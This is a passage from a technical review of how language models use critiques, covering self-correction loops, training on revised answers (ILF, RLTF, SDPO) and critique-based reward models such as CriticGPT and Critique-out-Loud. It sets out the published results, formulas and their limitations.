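CRITIC* beat rejection sampling by an average of 3.3 points with ChatGPT and 4.5 with text-davinci-003, and Gou and colleagues conclude that critiques guide the model better than fresh attempts do. With LLaMA-2, however, rejection sampling was ahead in five of nine comparisons, which are reported in an appendix. CRITIC* also had an advantage in the test because it could search and rejection sampling could not. Its consistent lead on AmbigNQ may come more from the search results than from the critiques.

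### When first answers are already good

Dastidar gives a formula for when a checking loop helps. Let p be the chance that an answer is right before checking. The checker flags a wrong answer with probability c, and the model then repairs it with probability r. The checker flags a right answer with probability f, and the "correction" breaks it with probability b. Accuracy after checking is

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

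so the loop helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb.

Gou and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT on GSM8K fit this formula. With p at 0.725, CRITIC repaired 32.2% of the wrong programs (cr) and broke 4.3% of the right ones (fb). The repairs added 8.9 points and the new errors removed 3.1. The loop helps a better model less, because there are fewer wrong programs to repair and more right ones to break. If p were 0.865 and the other rates stayed the same, the loop would add 4.4 points and remove 3.7, for almost no benefit.

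*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested correction methods on newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using about 100 questions from each dataset. CRITIC lowered the average GSM8K score from 86.5% to 77.5%. That is much worse than the formula predicts from the 2023 rates, which suggests that the newer models changed more right answers to wrong ones, corrected fewer wrong ones, or both. On a set of common-sense questions, CRITIC raised the average from 80.0% to 81.8%.

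Tools made a bigger difference to Reflexion, another method in the same study. Reflexion has a model write down what went wrong in an attempt before it tries again. On HotpotQA, it lowered the average score from 80.8% to 69.5% without tools and raised it to 88.0% with them.

### Tool-based checks in 2026 agents

Agents now routinely run checks of this kind. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) examined 7,745 public records of coding agents repairing software. It found that running code was common with every combination of agent and model, and that about 58% of the test runs succeeded.

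Running a test gives an exact result, but how useful that result is depends on the test. *ExecCritic* (2026) compared model-written tests with privileged tests that can detect whether a bug is gone. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-5.6 solved 81.5% without test feedback, 85.7% with the model-written tests and 89.7% with the privileged ones. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the figures were 61.6%, 62.3% and 73.4%, so the model-written tests added only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 11.8 for the privileged tests.

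Dastidar's spreadsheet agent, in which a small trained model checks the recalculated values, has a more detailed ablation. Better prompting and surrounding software raised the score of the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 80.25% to 89.75%, and the checking loop added the last 1.5 points.

The checker flagged only eight spreadsheets and approved 32 wrong ones. All eight it flagged were wrong, so f was zero in this test and the loop did no harm. CRITIC's interpreter loop made more repairs on GSM8K but also did more damage. Dastidar estimates that a checker that caught more errors could add up to eight points, while better repairs of the errors it already catches would add at most half a point.

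Dastidar then gave the checking job to Claude, the model that had edited the spreadsheets. The number of rescued tasks fell from six to two, even though separate software still did the recalculation. This fits Tayal and colleagues' point in their survey that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots. But the result comes from a single run with very few rescues. Dastidar also didn't try a large model that hadn't edited the spreadsheets, so the small checker's advantage could come from its training as much as from its independence.

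## Human critiques and training on the revised answers

CRITIC's corrections don't carry over to the next question. This is expensive if the critiques come from people, because somebody has to write a new one every time. If developers train the model on the critiques instead, they pay for each one once, and everyone who later uses the model gets a better first answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, add that people usually want a good answer straight away, and that human feedback is seldom available once a model is in use.

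A critique also contains more information than the feedback developers usually collect, which is a person's choice between two answers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that such a choice can take several minutes and yields a single bit. A critique can identify the mistake and propose a fix. An ideal answer written by a person would contain even more information, but Song and colleagues consider writing such answers too costly on a large scale.

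### Collecting critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Contractors wrote questions about more than 2,000 passages, then criticised the summaries a model wrote in response. They listed each summary's flaws, roughly from most to least serious. Each critique had to cover one specific flaw, so comments like "This answer could be better" were not allowed. The contractor labelled the flaw minor, medium, major or critical and, in most versions of the task, revised the summary to fix it. Each revision built on the previous one.

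In one example, the narrator of a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The model's summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The revision changes the setting to a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft and leaves the rest unchanged.

The training set included about 15,000 critiques and 14,000 revisions of such summaries. The researchers fine-tuned each model to write summaries, judge whether a summary has a flaw, write a critique, judge whether a critique is helpful, and revise a summary with or without a critique. Because one model learned all of these tasks, the critic had the same knowledge as the writer.

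Contractors found about 50% more flaws when they could see up to eight of the model's critiques. To check that the contractors weren't simply accepting bad suggestions, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other contractors found this flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it.

### Critiques, direct revisions and fresh summaries

Saunders and colleagues then had the models revise their own summaries, either directly or using a critique they wrote first, and measured how often the revision was better than the original. Revising with a critique appeared to work better than revising directly, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful.

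Writing several critiques takes extra computation. With roughly the same amount, a model could instead write eight new summaries and keep the one it rated least likely to have a flaw, which worked about as well. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best may have worked better than using critiques. The results were noisy, and Saunders and colleagues conclude that critiques may not be competitive once the comparison accounts for computation. However, the models used their own critiques, which human judges found helpful much less often than critiques by people, so the experiment doesn't show how much a human critique would have added.

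Among the five models, the larger ones improved their summaries by revising, with or without a critique, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. Small models did especially badly with critiques when they could not keep the original. Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Contractors found no flaws in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% of the weakest models'.

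### Detecting a flaw without describing it

A model may detect that an answer is poor and still fail to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues drew two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model rated how likely each answer was to have a flaw, and they kept the one with the better rating. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each critique was, and they kept the answer with the less serious one. If Q is the average quality of the answers kept, the gap is

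gap = Q(chosen by rating) − Q(chosen by critique)

A positive gap suggests that the model's ratings reflect problems that its critiques leave out. The gap was positive for summaries, where it stayed about the same as models got larger. It was also positive for satisfiability problems but negative for six-digit addition and for multiple-choice questions about a text.

The gap on summaries may not be due entirely to flaws that the model detects but leaves out of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise the writing style of a contractor whose answers tend to have more flaws, and give an answer a low rating without having found anything wrong with it. But if unstated flaws do explain part of the gap, training on a model's critiques will pass on only some of what the model can detect.

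### Imitation learning from Language Feedback

Constitutional AI fine-tuned a model on rewrites based on its own critiques. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did the same with critiques by people. Their method, Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), has five steps:

1. The model writes an answer: y(0) ~ π(· | x).
2. A person writes a critique, c.
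3. A model writes several revisions: y₁, …, y_N ~ π(· | x, y(0), c).
4. A model scores each revision for how well it incorporates the critique, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, y*.
5. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters to increase log π(y* | x).

The score in step 4 comes from asking a model whether the revision incorporates the critique, and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies:

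R(y) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The training examples leave out the draft and the critique, as in Constitutional AI. Developers can then collect critiques of the new model's answers and repeat the process.

Scheurer and colleagues tested one round of ILF on summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, an annotator described the most important shortcoming of a summary by text-davinci-001, an OpenAI model. The critiques averaged about 20 tokens, and 77% concerned missing information. The same model wrote five revisions of each summary and chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the chosen revisions, because OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning of text-davinci-001.

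### ILF as Bayesian inference

Scheurer and colleagues also give ILF a Bayesian interpretation. Bayes' rule describes how to update a starting belief, called the prior, in the light of evidence. Here the prior is the model's current distribution over answers, and the evidence is that the answer is good:

P(y | x, good) = π(y | x) × P(good | x, y) / P(good | x)

The updated distribution favours answers that people would consider good. Ideally, training would make the model match this distribution, but its denominator is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many to add up.

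ILF instead samples from a substitute distribution, q. It gets each sample by drawing a draft, collecting a critique and drawing a revision, and it gives more weight to revisions with a high score:

q(y | x) ∝ average over drafts and critiques of π(y | x, y(0), c) × exp(R(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β controls how strongly the score counts. With a very small β, almost all the weight goes to the highest-scoring revision, so keeping the best of five is a rough way to sample from q. Fine-tuning then moves the model towards q by increasing the average log π(y | x) over those samples. Alternating between sampling and fine-tuning is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method in statistics.

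Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a similar Bayesian interpretation when it includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. The argument for ILF assumes that the critiques are informative and the revisions are better than the drafts. If a critique is misleading, q shifts towards worse answers, and fine-tuning moves the model towards them too.

### Results on Reddit summaries

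Scheurer and colleagues first had human judges compare the revisions with the drafts, and had crowd workers check whether the revisions dealt with the main point of the critique.

| Revision | Preferred to the draft (%) | Main point addressed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written without a critique | 59.4 | 30.8 |
| Written with the critique | 63.9 | 49.6 |
| Best of five written with the critique | 69.1 | 57.4 |

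A score of 50% in the first column means equal quality, so revising without a critique produced about half of the final advantage. More than two-fifths of the chosen revisions still missed the main point of the critique. The selection method was also weak, since the revisions the model chose beat random ones only 56% of the time. Picking the longest revision did so 65% of the time, probably because most critiques asked for missing information and longer summaries had room for more of it.

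The next table shows how often judges preferred each system's summaries to ones written by people.

| System | Preferred to human summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 22.5 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the drafts | 27.3 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions (ILF) | 31.3 |
| ILF plus a reward model | 50.8 |

The model trained on the revisions scored four points higher than the one trained on the uncorrected drafts. It also scored 2.4 points higher than the one trained on human summaries, although the human summaries were better than the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues found that GPT-3 could predict the revisions more easily than the human summaries, which may have made them easier to learn from. But each score has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the lead over human summaries could be chance.

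For the last row, the researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries. The ILF model wrote 64 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked one. The chosen summaries were about as good as the human ones, though this figure comes from a separate round of judging. The reward model also worked well without ILF. When it picked from 64 summaries by text-davinci-001, the results were better than those of any model that had only been fine-tuned, including ILF. The benefits of the two kinds of feedback seem to add up, but training on revisions is attractive because the model needs little compute to write a single answer, and generating 64 summaries per post gives up that advantage.

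The critiques were slow to write. Annotators took an average of 62 seconds to choose between two summaries, 183 seconds to write a critique and 196 seconds to write an ideal summary. A critique took about three times as long as a choice, and only 13 seconds less than writing a summary. At this rate, 5,000 critiques would take about 250 hours. The project spent $40,000 on data collection and human evaluation. Critiques may save more time on long documents or programs, where finding a flaw can be much quicker than writing a correct version.

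ILF also needs a model that can follow a critique. In a simple test, the researchers asked GPT-3 models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The 175-billion-parameter model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 8.2% of the time. Small models have improved greatly since then, and by 2026 researchers were training models of about 8 billion parameters on feedback.

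### RLTF: training the first attempt

SCoRe and RLEF reward a model for improving its answer over several attempts. Song and colleagues found that this kind of training often barely improves the first attempt. Their approach, RLTF (reinforcement learning from text feedback), uses critiques during training to improve the answer a model gives without a critique.

They compared it with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

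RLTF has two versions, and both add something to ordinary reinforcement learning. The first is self-distillation. The model writes a draft, receives a critique and writes a revision, y(1). Training then changes the probability of that revision as a first answer, in the direction

A × ∇ log π(y(1) | x), where A = r(y(1)) − average reward of the drafts

Here ∇ log π(y(1) | x) is the change to the parameters that most increases the probability of the revision given only the task. Suppose one of four drafts is right, so the drafts' average reward is 0.25, and all four revisions are right. Each revision then has an A of 0.75 and becomes more likely. If the revisions were instead compared with one another, as in GRPO, A would be zero for all four, and the model would learn nothing from them when the critiques had worked best. A wrong revision has an A of −0.25 and becomes less likely. Fine-tuning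 only on successful revisions, as in ILF, does not penalize wrong ones, and it performed worse in Song and colleagues' tests.

This calculation has a known bias because the model wrote the revisions with the critique in its prompt but is being trained to answer without it. The exact correction multiplies each term by π(y(1) | x) / π(y(1) | x, y(0), c). For a long answer, this is a product of hundreds of ratios and can become very large or very small. In tests, even limited versions of the correction made training unstable, so Song and colleagues left it out.

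The second version, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique. If J(π) is the expected reward over the conversation, the aim is to maximise

J(π) + λ × average of log π(c | x, y)

where λ sets the weight of the prediction task. This helps most when success is rare. A model that solves one problem in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts to earn one reward, but it can learn from a critique of every failure. The trained model can also write critiques of its own answers when it is in use. In tests, these raised its accuracy further, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

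The table gives first-attempt results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first five rows are percentages of problems solved, and the last two are scores out of 10 from a model judge.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critiques | RLTF, self-distillation | RLTF, feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
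| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

RLTF more than doubled GRPO's score on two of the puzzles. On mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems, it added only a few points. GRPO reached 95.0% on Binary Matrix with ordinary training on two attempts, an exception to the claim that such training does little to improve the first attempt.

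Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The critiques came from Qwen3-235B, not from people. That model has about 30 times as many parameters as the one being trained, so some of the gain may come from knowledge transferred from the larger model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may be noisy or subjective and would probably need filtering.

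Two other methods from 2026 train a model both to answer well at the first attempt and to make better use of feedback. A model that revises better should produce better examples for training its own first attempts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FBOS-RL* on TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks, with feedback from a rule-based checker. Their method's best pass rate was higher than GRPO's by a relative 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 6% for Qwen3-14B. The larger model needed less than half as many attempts to match GRPO's best result. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes a similar pair of training objectives, with critiques from a judge.

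### SDPO: the same model as teacher

In ILF and RLTF, the model has to write a complete revision. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) avoid this step in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Distillation normally trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of a stronger one, the teacher. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its prompt. It computes the probability of each token in the student's answer given the feedback.

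Let f be the feedback and y₍<t₎ the part of the answer before position t. Training reduces

L = sum over t of KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. The teacher's probabilities stay fixed during each update, since otherwise the teacher could move towards the student and ignore the feedback. In effect, each possible next token v has its own reward:

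A(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(v | x, y₍<t₎) ]

This is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes:

```
def numbers_up_to_n(n):
    return list(range(1, n + 1))
```

The feedback is "Don't include n." In Python, `range(1, n)` already stops before n, so the fix is to remove `+ 1`. The teacher agrees with most of the answer and disagrees at the few tokens that determine where the range ends. To see the arithmetic, suppose these are the probabilities just after `range(1, n`:

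| Next token | Student | Teacher | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| `)` | 0.05 | 0.85 | +2.8 |

Training makes `+` less likely at this point and the closing bracket more likely. GRPO would penalise every token of the failed answer equally, including correct ones such as `def` and `return`.

SDPO often uses feedback other than critiques. For programming problems, the feedback can include an error message or a failed test, as well as a correct program if the model found one in another attempt. For science questions, it is only a correct answer from another attempt. Both kinds of information helped on programming problems, where accuracy after 60 training steps was 39.9% with error messages and test results, 42.6% with correct programs and 48.3% with both.

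Hübotter and colleagues' main test used 131 recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers, which is closer to ILF, reached 42.7%. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's answers were less than a third as long.

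Another experiment compared training a model on feedback with keeping the feedback in its prompt. It used nine very hard programming problems, with up to 2,750 attempts at each. Training on the feedback after each batch of attempts led to a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for fresh attempts by the unchanged model and 35.6% for a long conversation containing feedback from earlier attempts. The conversation reached its length limit after about 1,000 attempts on average, after which the system had to discard the oldest feedback. Nine problems is a small sample, but the result supports the idea that a model's parameters can store lessons that no longer fit in its prompt.

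### New problems and other subjects

The main LiveCodeBench result has a serious weakness. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 problems, using half of each problem's tests, and then measured accuracy on the same problems. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate training and test problems. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 training steps.

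| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO taught the models to solve the problems they had practised, including passing tests they hadn't seen, but it didn't make them better at programming in general. Even on the practised problems, GRPO overtook SDPO with both Qwen models after about 160 steps, twice the length of the original comparison.

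The science results held up better when models were tested on the subject they had trained on, where the original study had used separate test questions. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B scored 77.7% in chemistry with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO. However, its average score in three other sciences and tool use fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. Training with SDPO on biology, physics or materials science also lowered performance outside the training subject, but training on tool use did not. Hübotter and colleagues had found slightly less loss of general ability with SDPO than with GRPO, but they trained on programming and tested instruction-following, writing and general knowledge.

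Adhinarta and colleagues did not retest RLTF, which, unlike SDPO, rewards each revision based on whether it is correct. RLTF's gains in mathematics are small, but they come from problems outside the training set, so they are better evidence of general improvement than SDPO's programming results.

### Correct revisions that teach the wrong habits

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, offer an explanation for some of these losses. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 difficult mathematics problems, with and without a correct solution in the prompt, and counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which often mark uncertainty about the approach.

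| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and solution | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the solution available, the model had little reason to express uncertainty. The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct answers of each type. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2% after training on answers written with the solution in view, and to 51.0% after training on answers written without it. The first set of answers had trained the model to be brief and confident even when it no longer had the solution.

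SDPO had the same problem in mathematics. When the teacher could see a full solution, training lowered the model's AIME score by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up, without the reasoning that led to it, but the model was still worse than before training. Other researchers report similar failures. In *STEPS* (2026), SDPO and a related method led to shorter answers and declining scores across more than 12 configurations. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO reduced the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without instruction training, to zero within 20 steps.

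When a model is trained on revised answers, one bad revision can affect many later answers, not just the one being revised. Hübotter and colleagues warn that SDPO may not learn from uninformative or misleading feedback, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Checking the revisions against tests or an answer key removes the wrong ones, but it would not have prevented the damage in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where all 800 answers were correct.

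## Using critiques to train reward models instead

Fine-tuning on a revised answer teaches a model to write that answer, including its style and any remaining faults. A reward model instead learns to predict how good an answer is, so it can score answers that nobody has reviewed. Critiques can make those scores more accurate.

### From pairs of answers to a score

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons. For each task x, a person or a strong model chooses one answer, y₊, over another, y₋. To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y).

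The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₊ preferred) = σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices more probable, by minimising the loss

L = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give the example of a Python function that should open a file only if it lies inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". This is insecure, because the path of a file in `/safedir_old` starts the same way. Suppose a second answer has a secure check and a person prefers it, but the reward model at first favours the insecure one:

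| | Score, insecure answer | Score, secure answer | P(secure preferred) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| After training | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

The size of the loss gradient for each score is proportional to 1 − P, which falls from 0.65 to 0.21 as the model's scores come to match the person's preference. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and a score of 1.5 means little on its own.

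The simplest use of the score is best-of-N selection, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers, as with the 64 Reddit summaries. The score can also be the reward for training the policy by reinforcement learning, often with a penalty for drifting from the original model, as in RLEF.

### CriticGPT: help for the people who label

If the person in the example had overlooked the security hole, the reward model would have learned to score the insecure function higher. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out such problems to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. A critique affects the reward model only by changing the rater's label, because the model isn't given the critique itself.

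To create training data for CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

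When in use, the system samples 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

score + k × (number of problems listed)

Increasing k turns up more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would give the best training data.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did. They often deleted some of CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

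The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

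These results are from 2024, and most of the programs were short. Because of the cost, McAleese and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the improved labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant. They acknowledge that a critic with a consistent bias could pass it on to the labels and make the training worse.

### Critiques as extra input

A reward model can also read the critique itself. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had a language model criticise each answer separately and appended the critique to the answer. The loss becomes

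L = −log σ( r(x, y₊, c₊) − r(x, y₋, c₋) − m )

where c₊ and c₋ are the two critiques, and m is a margin that is larger when the person judged one answer much better than the other.

They trained reward models on 5,000 human comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The table shows how often the better answer got the higher score in the largest category, code and mathematical reasoning.

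| Starting model | No critiques (%) | Critiques by Llama 2 7B Chat (%) | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.5 | 43.1 | 75.0 |
| Command 35B | 71.8 | 73.9 | 85.3 |
| Command R 35B | 90.3 | 74.5 | 87.1 |

Good critiques helped the two weaker starting models, but poor ones lowered Llama 2's score below the 50% expected from guessing. Command R had already been trained on a lot of preference data. Even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered its score here, although they raised its score on trick questions from 73.9% to 82.5%.

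Ye and colleagues' best-known figure is that one comparison with a high-quality critique is worth about 40 without. It comes from a 35-billion-parameter reward model that did better when trained on 5,000 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques than on 200,000 without critiques. With critiques by Command R+, a weaker model, 5,000 comparisons matched about 90,000 without critiques, a ratio of 18. The benefit of Command R+'s critiques had largely disappeared at 200,000 comparisons.

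GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the critiques of the test answers, so the reward model's scores may partly reflect GPT-4 Turbo's judgment. To test this, Ye and colleagues had Command R+ score the answers directly from 0 to 10. It gave the better answer a higher score in only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs, and in 36.9% when it wrote a critique first. They conclude that critiques do more than transfer knowledge. But a result so far below chance probably means that many pairs tied and were counted as errors, which makes this a weak test.

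The design also has a running cost. Every answer needs a critique from the outside model before the reward model can score it.

### Critique-out-Loud: writing before scoring

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, removed the outside critic. An ordinary reward model has to do all its reasoning in one pass through the network, without generating any text. Their CLoud models keep the layer that generates text and add another that outputs the score. The model first writes a critique, ĉ ~ p(· | x, y), then computes the score r(x, y, ĉ). Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, calls such models "semi-scalar" because they produce both text and a number.

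In the paper's example, the question is how to improve reward models, and the answer is to use better data and a different statistical model. The critique is that both suggestions are valid, but the answer doesn't mention generating critiques out loud. The score is 0.379.

Training has three steps. The model learns to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which also labelled the better answer in each pair. It then writes its own critiques of all the training answers. Finally, it trains on those critiques with a combined loss:

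L = (Bradley-Terry loss, given the critiques) + λ × (loss for predicting the critiques)

CLoud raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 5.84 for a 70-billion-parameter one. When the models chose the best of 16 answers to difficult user requests, the chosen answers' win rate against a stronger model rose by only 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively.

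The second training step was essential. When Ankner and colleagues trained the reward models to score from the large model's critiques instead of their own, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger one. For the smaller model, that loss is larger than the entire gain from writing critiques. A reward model has to learn to score from the kind of critiques it will write in use, including their mistakes.

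Because critiques are sampled randomly, the model can also write several and average the resulting scores. With up to 16 critiques per answer, accuracy on reasoning problems rose by at most 0.70 points, and other categories didn't improve. This seems a small gain for so much extra text.

### Learning from critiques by people

Both of these designs got their critiques from language models. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead used people's explanations to train a reward model for questions about images and videos. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking answers and writing down their reasons. Questions that needed long answers took over eight minutes each on average.

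The reward model learned to write a critique and then a score. The explanations were accurate but terse, so GPT-4o expanded them, under instructions to add no new claims. The researchers tested several versions on 170 pairs of answers:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Questions with every pair ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 75 | 50 |
| Trained on the original human critiques | 79 | 57 |
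| Trained on the expanded critiques | 85 | 67 |
| Same model, given a human critique when scoring | 93 | 87 |

The last row shows how much a good critique can contribute, but the annotators wrote these critiques while ranking the same answers, so the critiques may simply reveal the ranking. Zhang and colleagues also trained the scoring layer on reference critiques, which hurt performance in CLoud and may explain some of the gap between the last two rows.

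A generative reward model reads two answers, writes a comparison and names the better one, without a scoring layer. Training usually rewards correct choices, but a model that guesses will be right half the time. If the model reaches the right choice through a bad argument, training reinforces the argument too.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to reward good arguments as well. Their 60,000 training comparisons include 12,000 with a human critique. The reward model doesn't learn to copy these critiques. Instead, a large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracts the key points from each, and a smaller model learns to write such a list, or rubric, for any pair of answers. A second small model compares the reward model's critique with the rubric and labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of each, the critique's quality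 is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets two points right, omits one and misstates one has a q of 4/7, or about 0.57. The reward is 0 for choosing the wrong answer, however good the critique is, and 1 + λq for choosing the right one.

EnGRICH uses critique-conditioned revision as a step in training a reward model. If every attempt at a comparison ends in the wrong choice, all the rewards are zero and the model has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH then gives the model one of its failed critiques, along with the rubric and labels, and asks for a revision without revealing which answer is better. If the revision reaches the right choice, it replaces the failed attempt.

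The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of reward models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B (%) | Gemma3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewards for correct choices | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rewards for correct choices and similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Training the smaller model simply to imitate the human critiques made it worse, though this method could use only the 12,000 comparisons that included a critique. EnGRICH performed best of the methods Li and colleagues used to train the same two models. UniRRM, a public 14-billion-parameter reward model trained on different data, averaged 71.2%.

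The human critiques provided a useful starting point, but much of the method's performance depended on ordinary preference labels. In the full method, the rubric writer keeps training alongside the reward model and earns rewards when its rubrics rank correct choices above wrong ones. When Li and colleagues froze the rubric writer after its initial training on human critiques, the Gemma model's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below the average from rewarding correct choices alone.

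Removing q from the reward lowered accuracy by about two points and hurt the quality of the critiques more. The share of correct choices that rested on an unreliable critique rose from 17.1% to 25.8%, as judged by GPT-5.5 against human critiques.

Li and colleagues also did what Ye's and McAleese's teams had not, and trained a policy with their reward model. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps:

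| Source of the reward | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Reward model trained on correct choices | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

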